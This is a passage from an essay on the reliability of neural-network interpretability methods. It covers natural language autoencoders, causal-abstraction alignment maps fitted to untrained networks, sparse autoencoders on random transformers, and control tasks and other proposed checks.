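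Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their objective doesn't require descriptions to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. To discourage private codes, they first train both copies on summaries that Claude wrote, then penalize the verbalizer if its choice of words drifts too far. These measures keep the descriptions fluent and make them sound like summaries, but they don't test whether a particular statement is true. For example, given a passage about a dynasty, a description may name a king whom the passage never mentions.

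A reader can catch that mistake by looking at the passage, but cannot check a statement about the model's intentions that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore often look for themes that recur across the descriptions, and confirm those themes by other methods. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the same work, has the bolder subtitle "Turning Claude's thoughts into text".

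In one confirmation, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". The description of its activation at the end of that line suggested a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to Claude's activation. About half the time, the new line ended as expected from the edit, usually with "mouse" or "house".

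The edit's success with the couplet shows that the reconstructor can turn English into a direction that has the expected effect. It is weaker evidence that the original activation contained a plan about a rabbit, because a direction for mice might produce mice whatever the activation contained. Researchers could test this by making the same edit where the verbalizer has mentioned a rabbit by mistake. If the edit worked just as well there, its success with the couplet would be little evidence of the original plan.

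The baseline that undermined the earlier methods doesn't explain all the results of the new one. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which Qwen3 8B had to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or a writer's native language. Qwen received either the text or descriptions of four to eight activations from it, and was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question. The descriptions must contain something that Qwen doesn't use when it answers directly from the text. The activations might already contain the judgement, or the verbalizer might have drawn the conclusion itself. Running the verbalizer on activations from a model that can't make these judgements would help to distinguish the two explanations.

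### A map that does the network's work

Putnam's second result has an exact counterpart for neural networks, which holds even if we require, as Chalmers does, that a mapping also hold in other circumstances. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove it in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* for *causal abstraction*, a theory of when a network counts as running an algorithm. The theory requires that if we intervene on one of the algorithm's variables and make the matching change in the network, both give the same new output.

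The matching change is easy if the variable has its own units, but it may be spread across all of them. Researchers therefore use an *alignment map* $\phi$, a reversible function that turns an activation vector into another list of numbers, in which the first few are supposed to be the variable. To give the network's run on input $a$ the variable's value from input $b$, they compute

$$h_{\text{new}} = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_b)_{\text{first}},\ \phi(h_a)_{\text{rest}}\big)$$

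and let the network continue from $h_{\text{new}}$. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction says how complicated $\phi$ may be. Sutter and colleagues make five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
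5. The network gives the right answers on the task.

They prove that, under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task counts as an abstraction of the network if $\phi$ can be any reversible function. This holds for any interventions that swap states produced by real inputs.

Roughly, this is because a complicated enough map $\phi$ can carry out the algorithm's steps itself. Each input leaves its own distinct state, so $\phi$ can in effect look up which input produced the state, work out what the algorithm would have computed from that input, and put the result in the first few numbers. After the swap, $\phi^{-1}$ can pick a state from which the network will give the output the algorithm predicts.

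The fifth assumption limits the theorem to algorithms that give the same answers as the network, but the experiments show that the problem also arises when the answers differ. Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks to act as $\phi$ and measured how often the output after a swap matched the algorithm's prediction.

One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm first determines whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. With nonlinear maps, untrained Pythia models, whose weights are random, matched the algorithm's predictions 100 per cent of the time. The two smallest models, which can't do the task even after training, also matched it when untrained. In a simpler task, deciding whether two pairs of vectors are both equal or both unequal, an untrained three-layer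 network reached over 80 per cent.

Training doesn't always find the map that the theorem guarantees. On the vector task, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent for another algorithm, which copies the first vector and then works out the answer. The maps for the sentences also failed on names that were not in their training data. Like the stone's mapping, they had worked because someone fitted them to particular cases.

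### Readable features in random networks

Sparse autoencoders are much simpler readers than these maps, but they can also mislead people when applied to random networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with randomized weights. In many settings, especially with the larger models, labels for the autoencoders' units got similar scores for predicting the units' activity whether the network was trained or random.

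Some of the labels from the random networks made sense. A randomly initialized network gives each word or word piece a fixed vector, and later random computations don't erase the differences between these vectors. An autoencoder can therefore find a unit for "trainers" or "papers", and a label for that unit can be accurate. When the researchers instead gave a word a new random vector each time it occurred, the labels did no better than chance. So the regularity came from the text, and the random network preserved it.

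The scores did not reflect one difference between trained and random models. In trained models, units in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of words, as we would expect of more abstract features, while in random models they mostly responded to only one or a few words. If a unit responds only to the word "coffee", labeling it "coffee" is no evidence that the network has learned anything about coffee.

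Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and made parts of the autoencoder random. They also tested autoencoders on artificial vectors built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version of this test, three of the four autoencoder designs explained 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features.

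On real activations, the most successful baseline started with random directions and could adjust each one by at most 37 degrees. Its labels scored nearly as well as those of a fully trained autoencoder, 0.88 against 0.90. It also did as well on a causal test, in which an edit should, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it says Parisians speak. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, a direction can stay within 37 degrees of its starting point and still gain a large learned component. Full training scored 0.72 to 0.74 on the causal test, while random directions that were kept fixed scored between 0.57 and 0.62, which is still uncomfortably high for directions that were never trained.

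### Which checks would have caught the failures

Researchers have proposed several ways to limit what a reader can contribute. The table shows which would have exposed each failure.

| Failure | Control comparison | Simpler reader | Intervention | New cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing models answer from the input | Yes | No | No | No |
| Describing models answer from their own knowledge | Yes | Yes | Only with a check on the target's answers | Yes |
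| Flexible maps fit untrained networks | Yes | Mostly | No | Yes |
| Labels score well on random networks | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Partly random autoencoders score well | Yes | No | No | Not tested |

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* for probes in 2019. If a probe learns to read a word's part of speech from activations, they train the same kind of probe to predict an arbitrary label for each word instead, so that "dog" might always be 17 and "run" always 4. The network has not learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorized them. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, and many popular probes had low selectivity.

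Shuffled biographies serve as the same kind of control for describing models, and random networks do so for maps and autoencoders. But each control removes only one source of help. Testing on random networks, as Heap and colleagues did, would not have revealed the problem Korznikov and colleagues found, which lies in the autoencoder. A control also measures what the reader could have contributed, which may be more than it actually contributed. If a model can name France's currency without seeing any activations, the activations may still contain the answer too.

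Restricting the reader to linear functions would have prevented most of the trouble with the sentences about Juana and Kristi. As the largest Pythia model in the experiment learned the task, the accuracy of the linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's. But the maps were sometimes more accurate than the model, so even linear maps may learn part of the task themselves. The restriction can also hide information that the network uses. Saurez and colleagues' linear reader missed most of the answers in a network that could divide modulo 97. In the dilemma that Sutter and colleagues describe, a powerful map may find anything, a weak one may miss what is there, and there is no principled way to decide how powerful the map should be.

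Elena Voita and Ivan Titov suggested measuring effort as well as accuracy, by counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. If the count includes the bits needed to specify the probe, a complicated probe is worthwhile only if it saves more bits than it adds. A fair measure of compression includes the size of the decompressor for the same reason. When the reader is a model with 8 billion weights that describes activations, almost all of the bits would go to specifying the model. Keeping its descriptions short doesn't help, because a short message can stand for a great deal if the recipient knows enough.

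Researchers usually check whether a network uses what a reader has found by intervening on the network's internal states. This check works well for the random transformers, which have no competent behaviour for a feature to control. But the flexible maps and the partly random autoencoders passed intervention tests because, in both cases, the researchers had trained part of the apparatus that carried out the intervention.

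Prakash and colleagues' experiments on stories and drinks avoid this problem. They copied whole vectors and fitted no map, so the surprising answer "beer" had to come from the model. Feng and Steinhardt did estimate a direction for their tags, but only by averaging. Researchers can learn more about the network from an intervention when they have to fit less beforehand.

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) gives three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property of the input. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. An untrained network fails the second condition, however well a map fits its activations, because it performs no task. It also fails the third, because without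 a task nothing it does would be a mistake.

Harding's conditions are less decisive for a trained network. By Sutter and colleagues' theorem, we can fit rival algorithms to a network that does its task perfectly, and if we test for use with an unrestricted map, each algorithm's variables will seem to be used. The conditions therefore need some limit on the map, as Wheeler's test for genes needed a consumer that is part of the organism.

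In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein set four standards for belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Coherence means, for example, that a model shouldn't treat both a statement and its negation as very likely. Uniformity means that the same representation should work across subjects. This is directly relevant to the factuality probes, whose scores could reverse on one topic and stay stable on others. The maps that failed on new names lack a similar uniformity.

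In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard defend causal abstraction as an account of what it is to run a program, and connect questions about representation with generalization and prediction. This link to generalization gives a reason to reject the maps for Juana and Kristi without first deciding how complicated a map may be. Those maps gave no predictions for sentences with new names, whereas a model that really kept track of the order of names should do so for any names.

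Researchers could run the same kind of test on a natural language autoencoder. They could train its target on shuffled biographies, so that the verbalizer couldn't guess the facts from the names, and check whether the descriptions include the fact that an imaginary Maria's favourite drink is tea. They could then change "tea" to "coffee" in the description, add the resulting difference to the target's activations and ask the target what Maria would order in a café. For comparison, they would make the same edit to descriptions in which the verbalizer had got the drink wrong. If the order changed to coffee only where the original description had been right, the researchers would have good evidence that the information about tea was in the target and not just in the verbalizer.
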